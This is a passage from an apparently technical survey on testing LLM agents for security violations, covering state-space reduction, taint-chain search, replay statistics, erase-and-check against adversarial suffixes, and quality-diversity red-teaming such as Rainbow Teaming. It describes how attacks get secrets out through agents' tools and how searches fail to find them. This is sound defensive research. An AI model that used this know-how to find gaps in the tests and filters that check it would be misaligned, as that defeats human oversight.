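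If the model chooses the actions, the state also includes memory and tool-call history, as in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of verification methods, so the tester can merge only summaries of the state. *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a way to learn such a summary, but counts it as good if the agent still succeeds at its tasks as often as before. The agent need not take the same actions, because replacing the history with a summary can change what it does next. A summary could meet that standard and still omit the one detail on which a rare violation depends.

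#### Merging under a depth bound

Without merging, a depth-first search covers the same traces as a breadth-first one, but with merging it can miss states within the bound. *Depth Bounded Explicit State Model Checking* (Udupa, Desai and Rajamani, 2016) gives an example with five states and a bound of 3. State 1 leads to states 2 and 3, state 2 leads to 3, state 3 to 4, and state 4 to 5. The search first follows 1, 2, 3, 4 and stops because it has used its three steps. It then backs up to state 1 and tries the direct step to state 3, but goes no further because it has already seen that state. It never visits state 5, even though the path 1, 3, 4, 5 takes only three steps.

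The fix is to store the smallest depth at which the search has reached each state, and to explore the state again if the search later reaches it by a shorter route. Udupa and colleagues prove that this works, though the simple version visits many states repeatedly. Breadth-first search doesn't have the problem because it always reaches a state by a shortest route first, but it needs more memory, so large model checkers tend not to use it.

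To save memory, these tools also store a short fingerprint of each state instead of the full state. Two different states can share a fingerprint, and the search then skips one it hasn't explored. The proof by Udupa and colleagues assumes that this doesn't happen. With random 64-bit fingerprints and 80 million states, the chance of at least one such collision is about 1 in 5,800. Most testers would accept that risk, but the result is then only very likely to be complete.

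### What merging does to the list of vectors

Even if the tester merges only equivalent states, the search no longer produces a full list of vectors. Suppose an agent can put a secret into a draft email by copying it from a file or by quoting an old message, and can then send the draft. If the state records only the draft's contents, both routes lead to the same state. The search continues from the first, drops the second and reports one violating trace. This correctly shows that the secret can leave. But if the counting rule separates vectors by where the secret came from, the list is missing one, and a developer who blocks only the file route will still have a leak.

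To keep both, the search has to record every transition, including those that lead to states it has already reached. This produces a graph in which every trace is a path. The graph can be small even when the list of traces is too long to store. A process with 20 stages and two ways through each has 21 states and 40 transitions but 1,048,576 complete traces. A tester can count these without listing them, by working through the graph and adding up the number of routes into each state. Each transition needs a label for the action that caused it, or the counting rule can't be applied. Alternatively, the tester can put the distinction into the state, as when the toy agent's five states became seven.

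The graph becomes hard to manage for larger systems. Valmari (2015), in *A State Space Tool for Models Expressed In C++ (tool paper)*, tested a program called ASSET on a ring of servers that pass a token around, where only the server holding the token may give its customer access. With ten servers, the ring has 81,933,120 states and 714,052,800 transitions, nearly nine per state. ASSET doesn't store transitions on its first pass, and recomputes them from every stored state if a later check needs them.

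### Calls that commute

Two calls commute if neither prevents the other and both orders lead to the same state. For example, if an agent deletes two calendar events, the calendar ends up the same whichever it deletes first. Partial-order reduction runs one order of commuting calls and skips the rest. Skipping them is safe only if the predicate also returns the same result whichever call comes first, including on the state between the two calls.

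Skipping traces that only reorder the same calls cuts the number of $k$-step traces by at most a factor of $k!$, which is 720 at depth 6. If all 100 actions of the agent commuted, so that order never mattered, there would still be about 1.7 billion different collections of up to six calls. Running them at five seconds each would take 270 years.

Deciding which calls commute is mostly manual work. Abuzakuk, Kermarrec and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agentic Workflows using Meta-tools*, merged the recorded runs of AI agents to find sequences they could bundle into a single tool. They treated read-only calls as typically commuting, but relied on people who knew the application to write the rules, because the decision depends on each tool's side effects and return values and they found it hard to automate. Their aim was to save model calls, so a wrong rule would have made their system somewhat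 less efficient, whereas in a completeness proof it can hide a violation.

It is easy to write a wrong rule for which calls commute. Many mail systems mark a message as read when the agent opens it, so a call that looks like a pure read can change what a later call for unread mail returns. Even when two calls do commute, their order may matter for counting vectors. The toy agent's two reads commute, but a tester who distinguishes vectors by which read came first would miss one vector by skipping either order.

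#### Postponing a call for ever

At each state, most methods of this kind choose a subset of the possible actions, called a stubborn set, rather than comparing whole traces. They leave the other actions for later because those actions will still be available and will have the same effect. *Stop It, and Be Stubborn!* (2015) points out that the basic version of this method may not preserve safety properties, because of the "ignoring problem".

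Suppose an agent can switch a display setting on and off. The switch is independent of every other action, so the search may try only the switch and postpone everything else. It turns the setting on, then off, which returns it to the start state. Because it has already visited that state, it stops. Although each postponement looked harmless, the search never tried to post the secret.

*The Inconsistent Labelling Problem of Stutter-Preserving Partial-Order Reduction* (2019) lists formal conditions for a stubborn set. One requires that the chosen action doesn't block paths the search has left out, and another exists only to stop the search ignoring an action for ever. ASSET uses the simpler remedy from *Stop It, and Be Stubborn!*. It checks, using only the reduced set of states, that the system can still get from every state the search has reached to one where it stops for good. If so, the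 basic method is enough for safety properties. The agent with the switch would fail this check, so the tester would at least know that the result was unreliable.

Postponement can also make a depth-bounded search miss violations. If the search always flips the switch first, it reaches a violation that needs three steps only at step 4. A search with a bound of 3 therefore misses it, although ordinary enumeration to the same depth would have found it. Choosing one representative from each class of equivalent traces avoids this, because reordering a trace doesn't change its length.

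An ideal search runs exactly one representative per class. *Quasi-Optimal Partial Order Reduction* (Nguyen, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2018) presents a family of programs in which the number of classes grows in proportion to the program's size $n$, while a leading method runs a number of redundant orders that grows like $2^n$. Avoiding all the redundancy requires solving an NP-hard problem, so no known algorithm handles every case quickly. The paper's own method approximates the ideal as closely as the user wants. In the experiments, which included packages from the Debian operating system, an approximation that took little computation was enough to remove the redundancy altogether. Redundant runs make the search slower but don't affect its completeness.

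### Interchangeable arguments

Suppose an agent can post to any of ten web addresses, and nothing in the environment distinguishes one from another. Six posts can produce a million different sequences of addresses. But if the names don't matter, the sequences differ only in which posts share an address, and there are only 203 such patterns.

*Techniques for Distributed Reachability Analysis with Partial Order and Symmetry based Reductions* (2009) states the condition for programs with several processes: permuting the processes' identities must leave the system's behaviour unchanged. It adds that deciding whether two states are equivalent can, in general, require the full set of states, which the tester wanted to avoid building. In practice, testers write a function that converts each state to a standard representative. In Valmari's ring, the function rotates the ring until the server holding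 the token is server 1. If the function misses some symmetries, the search does extra work but stays correct.

Valmari's results for ten servers show what the two reductions achieve separately and together.

| Reduction | States | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81,933,120 | 262 |
| Symmetry | 8,193,312 | 59.5 |
| Partial order (stubborn sets) | 1,514,900 | 4.6 |
| Both | 151,490 | 0.9 |

Together, the two techniques give a 541-fold reduction and lose nothing when the modeller applies them correctly, but they extended the search by only five servers. The unreduced search finished ten servers and passed Valmari's limit of 100 million states at eleven, while the search with both reductions reached fifteen. Each extra server still roughly tripled the number of states. This example is unusually favourable because every server runs the same code, whereas an agent's tools mostly do different things.

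Symmetry reduction fails when the property being checked names one of the interchangeable components. Valmari wanted to check that customer 0 eventually gets access after asking for it. The standard representative renumbers the ring, so customer 0 becomes customer 1 just before getting access, and ASSET wrongly reported that customer 0 never got in. Valmari corrected the answer by adding a variable to track the original customer 0, but this eliminated the entire saving from symmetry.

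The same thing can happen with web addresses. If one of the ten is on the outgoing filter's allowlist, it isn't interchangeable with the others. A tester who uses a blocked address to represent all ten will wrongly conclude that no post gets through.

If a learned model chooses the actions, the names may affect the model's choices even when they make no difference to the environment. In the network simulator described above, Ondřej and colleagues trained attacking agents on five versions of a network and tested them on a sixth, with only the numerical addresses differing between versions. Agents that had tied their decisions to particular addresses did much worse on the sixth version, while agents based on pretrained language models did best. These agents were simulated attackers rather than office assistants, but the experiment shows that an agent need not share the symmetries of its environment.

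### Following data to dangerous tools

Many security rules concern data from an untrusted source reaching a dangerous tool. A tester checking such a rule can start at the dangerous tool, work backwards to whatever could supply its input, and skip every trace that doesn't connect an untrusted source to the tool.

Wu and colleagues did this for 20 applications with 998 tools in total. They first scanned the tools' source code for five kinds of dangerous calls: running system commands, running code, making network requests, querying databases and filling in page templates. They counted a tool as a sink only if its inputs could influence what it passed to such a call, which left 199 sinks.

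They then built chains backwards from each sink. They linked one tool to another if the first returned a value that the second could accept, or stored something that the second could later read. These rules are deliberately too loose, so the researchers used a language model to discard chains that made no sense as part of a realistic task, which left 2,388. For each remaining chain, they looked for a user request that made the agent carry it out, and accepted a request only if it worked five times in a row. They found one for 2,213 chains. Finally, they ran those chains with test inputs and checked whether an unsafe effect occurred at the sink.

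They confirmed 365 vulnerabilities in 19 of the 20 applications, and 302 of them needed more than one tool. Without the chain-building step, the same system found only 63. Building chains also greatly reduced the number of tool sequences to examine. Chains in a sample of 200 averaged 3.7 links, or nearly five tools. An average application in the study had 50 tools, which gives over 300 million sequences of length 5, but the researchers had to examine only about 119 chains per application.

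This is clearly an effective way to find vulnerabilities, but a claim of completeness would also need a link for every route data can actually take. Wu and colleagues instead checked whether the links and chains the system kept were real. They confirmed by hand 714 of 740 sampled links and 183 of 200 complete chains, so most were. They did not measure how many real chains the system missed.

The search could have missed vulnerabilities in several places. A language model filtered the chains by whether a user would plausibly want such a task. The paper's example of a chain to discard is a tool that summarises a document followed by one that creates a database index. Few users would ask for that, but someone who has planted instructions in the document isn't limited to what users ask for. Another 175 chains remain untested because the researchers found no reliable request for them. The search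 also excludes harm done by sending an email or deleting a file, since neither is in the five categories of dangerous call.

The greatest difficulty is the model itself, because it reads every tool's output and can copy any part of it into a later argument. A graph that allowed for this would link almost every tool to every later one, so pruning would remove very little. A missing link rules out data passing between two tools only if a program outside the model enforces the separation. Wu and colleagues recommend, as a defence, a design in which tools pass each other data only through declared fields, with a label that says where the data came from. A tester of such a system could safely skip the unconnected traces, provided the enforcement works.

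Chen and colleagues reduce the search space by prompting a language model for abstract patterns of tool calls before anyone writes a full test case. There are far fewer patterns than test cases, and requesting patterns of different lengths made the tests more varied. But the output doesn't show whether the model missed any patterns.

### Covering every combination of a few settings

Testers also vary conditions, such as whether the agent has memory or whether an email has an attachment. Ten settings that are each on or off give 1,024 combinations. A $t$-way test suite asks for less. For any $t$ of the settings, every combination of their values must appear in at least one test. With $k$ settings of $v$ values each, that makes

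$$\binom{k}{t}\,v^t$$

combinations to cover. For pairs of the ten settings, this is $45\times4=180$. Every test covers 45 of them at once, and six tests are enough for all 180.

One way to build the six tests is to turn every setting off in the first and turn each setting on in exactly three of the other five, using a different set of three for each setting. There are exactly ten ways to choose three tests from five, so each of the ten settings gets its own set. Any two settings are both on in at least one test, because three plus three is more than five. Each is also on in some test where the other is off, because their sets differ, and both are off in the first test.

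So six tests replace 1,024 and still cover every pair of values, but they don't guarantee coverage of larger combinations. There are 120 ways to choose three of the ten settings, and for 30 of them no test has all three on. If a violation occurs only when all three settings in one of those groups are on, all six tests will pass.

The same idea works for traces if each step is treated as a setting and each action as a value. With ten actions, covering every pair of actions at every pair of steps takes at least 100 traces, however long the traces are, while there are a million possible traces of length 6. But a suite that covers only pairs may not contain the toy agent's three-action violation.

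A tester can also underestimate how many settings a violation involves. Suppose a secret leaks when memory is on and an email has an attachment, unless an outgoing filter is on. The leak depends on three settings, because the filter has to be off, but a tester might count only memory and the attachment. The six-test suite may include only one test with both of those on, and if the filter is also on in that test, the suite covers the pair without finding the leak. So the parameters counted in Kuhn and colleagues' argument must include every condition that could suppress the failure as well as those that cause it.

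## What can be enumerated when the agent is a language model

The completeness proof needs a finite list of actions and a replay that always ends in the same state. A language model provides neither, because its input is free text and its output is partly random. The model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, and the software draws one, adds it to the text and repeats. Two runs from the same inbox can therefore end in different tool calls.

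A tester can still enumerate tool calls, inputs or tokens, but a complete search of each proves something different.

### Tool-call traces with the model left out

The simplest approach is to leave the model out. The tester covers every sequence of up to $d$ calls, as if the model might choose any of them, and checks whether the tools, permissions and filters ever allow a violation. Any trace a real model produces within those limits is one of these sequences, so a clean result supports the claim that no model can break the rule within $d$ of these calls from this start state, whatever its version, prompt or sampling settings. Computer scientists call this an over-approximation because the search covers more than the agent would do. It also avoids having to predict the model's behavior, which *SoK* (2025), a paper on agent permissions, argues is as hard as the halting problem.

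*Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) gives an example small enough to check by hand. An agent has two permissions, the first for one deletion of object B and the second for one deletion of object A. A checking program goes through the permissions in order and uses up the first that fits. A developer then widens the first permission to cover either object.

| Trace | Before the change | After the change |
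|---|---|---|
| delete A, delete A | second call blocked | allowed |
| delete A, delete B | allowed | second call blocked |
| delete B, delete A | allowed | allowed |
| delete B, delete B | second call blocked | second call blocked |

Four traces establish, for every model, that the wider permission has two faults. It lets the agent delete A twice, which the task forbids. It also breaks a legitimate task, because deleting A first uses up the only permission that covers B.

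For larger systems, Shivakumar and colleagues use machine-checked proofs that also cover arguments nobody has listed. They tested their checks on 51 permission changes they wrote themselves. The checks certified all 21 changes that kept every declared task working and none of the 30 that broke a task. Where no proof applies, they search a finite model of the possible tool results and human approvals. The conclusions of this search hold only if the model includes everything that can happen.

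In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) applied a search of this kind to a calendar assistant with three tools, which listed events, changed an event and sent email. In their example of harm, which involves no attacker, a user books a treatment appointment for a sexually transmitted disease that clashes with a meeting, and the agent reveals the reason when it emails the user's colleagues about the meeting's new time.

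The researchers first identified what users and other attendees could lose, and turned this into two rules. An email must not contain anything its recipient isn't entitled to see, and the agent must email each attendee once, immediately after changing an event. They then described the agent in Alloy, a modelling language designed by Daniel Jackson, who also proposed the small-scope hypothesis. Messages in this description carry labels for confidentiality and integrity, and a predicate detects when private data reaches an unauthorised tool.

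Alloy's analyser checks every trace up to a bound. It quickly found violations, such as private data in an outgoing email, when there was no policy, and found none with the policies in place. It also confirmed that the agent could still create an event, move it and notify people. This check is necessary because a policy that blocked every call would also prevent every leak.

These results are preliminary. They omit the bound and the number of traces, and the researchers had not yet built the program that would intercept real calls. The proof also relies on correct labels. If a tool labels a private event title as public, the real agent can leak it even though the analyser found no violation.

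Labels make the free-text problem finite, but they have to record everything the rule depends on. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a checker that approves or refuses each change an untrusted agent makes to its own plan. Zhu and Wang explored a model of the checker with 340 states and 419 transitions. In 48 test cases where the plan drifted outside the approved task, the checker let no forbidden state through, and it allowed all 48 harmless counterparts to finish. A simpler checker, which tracked only the sequence of actions, blocked every sequence classified as bad in the model. But in 11 cases it let every operation through because the violation depended on details it didn't track, such as which resource a call used or whether an approval was out of date. A tester who enumerated only sequences of actions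 could have declared all 11 safe.

Coarse labels also keep the count manageable. Metere (2026), in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, treats the model as an adversary that can request any of ten declared capabilities, such as network access, or something undeclared. There are then $11^8$ possible sequences of eight requests, or about 210 million. The paper also reports a proof for 100 requests that used a constraint solver, but the released code uses plain enumeration, which would have to try about $10^{60}$ sequences for the three capabilities in that example. According to *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, existing verified systems handle between 5 and 30 actions, and none of the 38 studies it reviewed applied model checking to realistic tasks with hundreds of actions.

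The survey also warns against letting a language model write the formal description. On one benchmark, 96 percent of the planning problems that GPT-4o translated from plain language were valid in form, but only 25 percent had the intended meaning. If the description is wrong, even a complete search of it can easily find no vulnerabilities in an agent that has them.

An enumeration that leaves out the language model may list many traces that no model would produce. Any agent that can read private mail and send email has violating traces unless something outside the model blocks them. *AgentRFC* (2026) describes replaying a model checker's violating traces against live software that implements agent communication protocols. The checker stops at its first violation, so the researchers ran it separately for each of 11 rules, which gives at most one example per rule. To replay a trace on an agent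 that uses a language model, the tester also needs an input that makes the model take those steps. If the tester can't find one, as happened with 175 of the chains that Wu and colleagues built, it remains unknown whether the trace is a real threat.

### A fixed list of inputs to one fixed model

A tester who cares about one agent can put the model back and hold everything else constant. If the model always gives the same answer to the same text and the environment is predictable, $n$ runs cover $n$ inputs. If no run breaks a rule, the tester has proved that this model, with these settings, breaks no rule on those inputs. The proof does not cover reworded inputs or an updated model.

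In *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) enumerated the states a language model could reach in simple games that involve chance. They turned each game state into a text prompt and fixed the random seed so that the model's answers didn't vary. Their tool prompts the model for an action in the start state, works out every state that could follow, and repeats this for each new state until it finds no more. A model checker then calculates the exact probability of reaching a bad state.

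In one game, a taxi has to avoid running out of fuel. In another, Frozen Lake, the player crosses a four-by-four grid with holes in the ice and slips sideways two times out of three.

| Model | Probability of running out of fuel | Probability of falling through the ice |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5b | 0 | 0.98 |
| Llama 3.2 3b | 1 | 0.97 |
| Gemma 3n e4b | 1 | 0.96 |
| Gemma 3 4b | 0 | 0.96 |
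| Mistral 7b | 1 | 0 |

The two Gemma models are from the same Google family, but one always runs out of fuel and the other never does. A developer can therefore infer very little about one release from a proof about the previous one.

Two of the zeros are also less reassuring than they look. Mistral avoids the holes in the frozen lake, but it can reach only four squares and the goal is six moves from the start, so it can never finish. DeepSeek gave two invalid answers in the taxi game, so its result depends partly on how the tool handles answers it can't parse.

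The method works because each prompt describes only the current state. Frozen Lake needs at most 17 prompts, however long the game lasts. But an agent's prompt usually contains its whole history, so the number of prompts grows as fast as the number of traces. Querying the model is also slow. DeepSeek took more than four hours to cover 17 states on the team's computer, and it timed out after five hours on a third game, a stock market simulation.

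### Token sequences

Every message and tool call is a string of tokens, so in principle a tester could enumerate everything the model might write. With a vocabulary $V$, there are $|V|^L$ outputs of length $L$. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) gives this as one reason nobody can calculate the exact probability of a harmful output. The table assumes a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a machine that checks a million sequences a second.

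| Length in tokens | Sequences | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10^5$ | 0.1 seconds |
| 2 | $10^{10}$ | 2.8 hours |
| 3 | $10^{15}$ | 32 years |
| 4 | $10^{20}$ | 3.2 million years |

The claim would be the most detailed, since it covers every possible output of this model up to length $L$ for a given input. But a tool call with a file name and an address can easily take 20 tokens, and searching every output is infeasible beyond two tokens.

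Most of these sequences are gibberish with almost no probability, so researchers have looked for ways to skip them. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) keeps only the few most likely tokens at each step. With three tokens per step, ten steps give 59,049 sequences, which a computer can easily check. The result is complete only for the model restricted to those tokens. If the kept tokens hold 95 percent of the probability at every step, the search covers 36 percent of the total probability after 20 steps.

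*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) tracks how much of the output probability remains unexplored. Its program always extends the most probable unfinished sequence and checks each finished one with a predicate. Suppose outputs with a combined probability of 90 percent have passed, 2 percent have failed and 8 percent remain unresolved. The probability of a violation must then be between 2 and 10 percent. This range has no sampling error and is valid whenever the tester stops.

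On five open models, BEAVER certified prompts as risky up to 7.6 times as often as a sampling method did, with fewer passes through the model. It needs the model's full next-token probabilities, so it suits open models and developers testing their own models. It produces a range for one prompt rather than a list of attack vectors, and the unresolved 8 percent could contain any number of attack vectors.

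### How many replays a sampled agent needs

If a tester replays the same inputs to an agent that samples its output, it may break a rule on one run and not on the next. Let $q$ be the probability that a replay ends in a violation. If the replays are independent, all $m$ of them pass with probability

$$(1-q)^m.$$

At $q=5\%$, 20 replays miss the violation 36 percent of the time, since $0.95^{20}\approx0.36$. For 95 percent confidence, the tester needs $(1-q)^m\le0.05$, which gives $m\ge\ln 0.05/\ln 0.95\approx58.4$, or 59 replays.

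| Probability of a violation per run | Chance that 20 replays all miss it | Replays needed for 95 percent confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 1 in a million | 5 |
| 5% | 36% | 59 |
| 1% | 82% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 98% | 2,995 |

These figures are for a single violation, and a complete list needs more replays. Suppose ten inputs each lead to a different attack vector 5 percent of the time. With 59 replays of each input, the tester has only a 61 percent chance of finding all ten vectors. Raising that chance to 95 percent takes 103 replays of each.

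Published tests often use far fewer runs. *No Attack Required* (2026) tested 402 agent skills, which are packages of instructions and code that an agent can load, and ran each input three times. If a behaviour occurs on 5 percent of runs, three runs have an 86 percent chance of missing it. A behaviour must occur on at least 63 percent of runs to have a 95 percent chance of appearing in three. Three runs may be enough to find violations, but not to rule them out.

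Requiring an attack to work repeatedly makes the list less complete. A request that works half the time has a 3 percent chance of passing Wu and colleagues' test of five successes in a row. The test makes the reported findings more reliable, but it excludes attacks that an attacker could retry until they work.

The formula fails if the replays aren't independent. With a fixed random seed, or a server that returns a stored answer, 20 replays may give the same result 20 times, and a violation with a 5 percent chance of occurring would then be missed 95 percent of the time.

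The tester also doesn't know $q$ in advance. After 59 clean replays, they can conclude only that $q$ is probably below 5 percent. If $q$ were 0.01 percent, an agent that handled 100,000 such requests a day would still break the rule about ten times daily.

### Why temperature zero is not enough

The temperature setting controls how often the software draws less likely tokens. At zero, it always takes the most likely one, which is called greedy decoding. The output can still vary between runs, so greedy decoding does not guarantee deterministic replay.

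Rounding is one reason a language model can give different outputs for the same input. Computers round after each addition, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the last digit. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out slightly larger than 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). A server that processes several users' requests together may add in a different order depending on the number of requests. If two tokens are nearly tied, this can change which one ranks first, and a single different token can change everything after it. The provider may also update the model without changing its name.

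*LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) recommends recording the prompt, model version, inference parameters, tool configuration and permissions with each run. These records show whether two runs used the same setup, but they don't make the outputs match. To replay a run exactly, the tester can record the model's outputs and feed them back in. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) formalizes this by putting model outputs, random numbers, clock readings and human decisions into one recorded sequence. Replaying a run, like scoring a stored trace, doesn't test whether the model would make the same choices again.

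Even perfectly repeatable greedy decoding would cover only one output per input. As *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) points out, it never selects alternatives that a sampling decoder eventually will. Suppose a model's next token has a 60 percent probability of beginning a refusal and a 40 percent probability of beginning a call that posts a secret. A test at temperature zero always produces the refusal, but an agent that samples from those probabilities starts the call in about two out of five runs.

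A sampling agent may rarely produce the greedy output. If the most likely token has a probability of 90 percent at every step, the agent produces the full 30-token greedy output on only 4 percent of runs. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) therefore measures the probability that a sampled continuation is harmful, even when the tester sees a refusal. Replays used to support a completeness claim about a deployed agent have to use its deployed settings. Temperature zero is more useful for reproducing a known failure.

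### Erase-and-check

Exhaustive checking produced one early guarantee about free text. In *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023), Kumar and colleagues studied safety filters, which are models that decide whether a prompt is harmful. An attacker can sometimes get a harmful prompt past a filter by appending apparently meaningless tokens.

Their method, erase-and-check, runs the filter on the full prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on until it has removed $d$ tokens. It rejects the prompt if the filter flags any version. If the attacker appended at most $d$ tokens, one of these versions is exactly the original harmful prompt, so the method rejects any prompt that the filter would have caught without the added text.

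With $d=20$, the method needs 21 checks to cover every possible suffix of up to 20 tokens, of which there are about $10^{100}$ with a vocabulary of 100,000. It needs so few because it enumerates the possible erasures rather than the suffixes. The guarantee holds only if the filter recognises the original prompt and the attacker leaves that prompt intact, so it doesn't cover reworded requests.

The number of checks grows quickly when the attacker can insert tokens anywhere. For a prompt of 100 tokens with up to five scattered additions, the method has to check about 79 million versions. Kumar and colleagues called running time the method's main limitation. They also found that longer erasures led to more false alarms on safe prompts, because each extra version is another chance for a false alarm. If the filter had an independent 1 percent chance of wrongly flagging each version of a safe prompt,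 it would reject 19 percent of safe prompts after 21 checks each.

The team also proposed three variants that need less computation. One checks a random sample of the shortened prompts, and the other two use the filter's scores or gradients to choose which tokens to erase. They reported that all three worked against a well-known automated attack, but none keeps the guarantee, because each can skip the one shortened prompt that the guarantee depends on.

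Much of the later work on certificates has been statistical. Wadhwa and colleagues list certificates for risks in multi-turn conversations and for agents' choice of tools, which they say rely on sampling or randomised smoothing. Randomised smoothing adds random changes to the input and combines the results. BEAVER gives exact bounds for a single prompt, but uses sampling to cover a whole distribution of adversarial prompts. For every model and task tested, it concluded with 95 percent confidence that at least 42 percent of that distribution was risky.

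## How quality-diversity search works and how it misses vectors

When there are too many traces to run, testers can use quality-diversity search, a family of heuristic methods that look for many different good examples instead of a single best one. The search keeps an archive divided into cells. A rule called the descriptor assigns each trace to a cell, and each cell holds the best trace found for it so far.

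### MAP-Elites

*Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) presents MAP-Elites, an algorithm designed to show how good a solution can be in each region of a design space. In one example, an engineer looks for the fastest robot at each combination of height and weight. Speed is the score, and height and weight are the descriptor.

The toy agent from earlier, with the actions `r`, `s`, `w` and `p`, has 64 traces of length 3. Suppose the tester gives a trace 1 point if it breaks the rule and 0 otherwise, and uses the set of tools in the trace as the descriptor. There are then 14 cells: four for a single tool, six for two tools and four for three. The search works like this:

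1. Run a few random traces and put each in its cell, keeping the better one if two land in the same cell.
2. Choose an occupied cell at random and copy its trace.
3. Change the copy at random, for example by replacing one action.
4. Run the new trace from the start and work out its score and its cell.
5. Keep it if the cell is empty or if it scores higher than the trace already there. Discard the loser.
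6. Go back to step 2 until the budget runs out.

For instance, if the archive holds `rwp`, changing `w` to `s` gives `rsp`. This trace breaks the rule, so it replaces any harmless trace in the cell {r, s, p}, such as `rps`.

Keeping a varied archive helps because a mediocre trace in one cell may be one change away from a good trace in another. In an experiment with small neural networks, Mouret and Clune found that MAP-Elites filled more cells than three other methods given the same number of trials. Random sampling came second, ahead of a conventional evolutionary algorithm and an earlier quality-diversity method. They called the data preliminary.

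### Go-Explore

Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019), in *Go-Explore*, worked on video games in which a player may need hundreds of precise moves between rewards. They thought earlier learning programs failed at these games for two reasons. A program would leave a promising area and forget how to get back, or it would try to return but make random moves on the way and never arrive. Go-Explore avoids both problems by storing the places it has reached:

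1. Choose a cell from the archive, preferring, for example, cells it has rarely visited or that recently led to new ones.
2. Return to the state in that cell, usually by restoring a snapshot.
3. Take further actions from there, at random in the simplest version.
4. Assign each state along the way to a cell.
5. If the cell is new, store the state and the trace that led to it. If not, replace the old trace only if the new one scores higher or is shorter.

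MAP-Elites changes a trace and reruns it, whereas Go-Explore adds actions to the end of a trace. The simplest descriptor in the games was the screen, shrunk to 11 by 8 pixels with eight shades of grey. This allows about $3\times10^{79}$ cells, but nearly all match no screen a game can show, so the percentage of cells filled is meaningless.

Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), in *First return, then explore*, also tried a descriptor based on the player's room and position. With it, the search found all 255 rooms of the game Pitfall. The researchers could call this complete because they knew the total number of rooms, whereas testers of AI agents don't know how many attack vectors exist.

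### Rainbow Teaming

*Rainbow Teaming* (2024) used MAP-Elites to find a wide range of prompts that lead a language model to give harmful answers. The archive is a grid with risk categories on one axis and attack styles on the other, and each cell holds one prompt. A language model rewrites a stored prompt to fit a chosen cell, and the model under test answers the new prompt. A judge model then decides whether the new prompt works better than the one already in the cell. Samvelyan (2024) reports in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* that the method helped evaluate and improve the safety of Meta's Llama 3 models.

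The designers choose the categories before the search starts, which *Rainbow Teaming* lists as a limitation. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, used a similar grid with 14 risk categories to train models that write attacks. They reported a 28 percent improvement in coverage of the grid over earlier training methods, but the grid has no separate cell for an attack in a style that nobody listed.

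### Four ways to miss a vector

#### Two vectors share a cell

The traces `rsp` and `srp` use the same three tools, so both belong in the cell {r, s, p}, and they have the same score. Under Mouret and Clune's rule, a new trace must score higher than the stored one to replace it, so the search discards whichever of the two it finds second. In some versions, a new trace also replaces one with an equal score, so the two can replace each other repeatedly. Either way, the final archive contains at most one of the two vectors, even if the search ran both.

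A tester can avoid this loss by saving every violating trace in a separate log. *RainbowPlus* (2025) similarly keeps, within each cell, every prompt that passes a quality threshold. But a log helps only if the search runs the second trace. Once a cell's occupant has the top score, the score no longer directs the search toward other traces in that cell.

A finer descriptor would separate the two vectors. If it recorded the order of the tools, each of the 64 traces would have its own cell, and filling the archive would mean running every trace. *Quality-Diversity Optimization as Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) points out that the number of cells in a fixed grid grows exponentially with the number of features. *Vector Quantized-Elites* (2025) describes dividing the space into cells as the main challenge in using MAP-Elites. A security tester would ideally use a descriptor that gives every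 vector its own cell, but would have to know the vectors already to write one.

#### The search can't produce the action

Suppose the starting traces contain only `r`, `s` and `w`, and the search creates new traces by swapping two actions or copying one action over another. The search can never introduce `p`, so it can fill at most seven of the 14 cells and will never find a violation.

Mouret and Clune note that a cell may stay empty because nothing fits it or because the search failed to produce something that does. The empty cell looks the same in both cases.

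With four actions, the tester could easily notice that `p` was missing. When a language model rewrites prompts, nobody has a list of what it can produce, and it may refuse to write some prompts and never generate others. A prompt may also fail to make the agent under test take the action the tester wants. Bhatt and colleagues, for example, report that none of 1,000 random prompts made their agent run a shell command.

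#### The search drops an intermediate step

A problem is deceptive if following the score leads away from the best solution. *Overcoming Deceptiveness in Fitness Optimization with Unsupervised Quality-Diversity* (2025) gives the example of a maze in which conventional methods typically settle for a poor solution. Quality-diversity search reduces this risk because it can keep a low-scoring trace that has a cell to itself, but within each cell it still keeps only the highest-scoring trace.

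Suppose a tester runs Go-Explore on the toy agent, with the last tool as the descriptor, one new action per visit and a preference for shorter traces. The search soon fills its cells with the one-action traces `r`, `s`, `w` and `p`. Every later trace has two actions and lands in a cell that already holds a shorter one, so the search drops it. It drops even `rs`, which is one step from a violation. The archive therefore never changes again, and the search never runs a trace of three actions.

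Taking three random actions per visit would fix this example, since each visit to the start state would then have a 1 in 32 chance of producing a violation. But the tester would first have to notice the problem. Ecoffet and colleagues warn that grouping too many states into one cell prevents exploration, and they adjusted their screen-based descriptor automatically during the search.

#### The budget runs out

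Plain random sampling gives a useful baseline. If each draw is equally likely to be any of the 64 traces, the chance that a given trace is still missing after 64 draws is

$$\left(\tfrac{63}{64}\right)^{64} \approx 36.5\%.$$

The chance of having seen both `rsp` and `srp` by then is only 40 percent. The average number of draws needed to see all 64 traces is

$$64\left(1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots+\tfrac1{64}\right)\approx 304.$$

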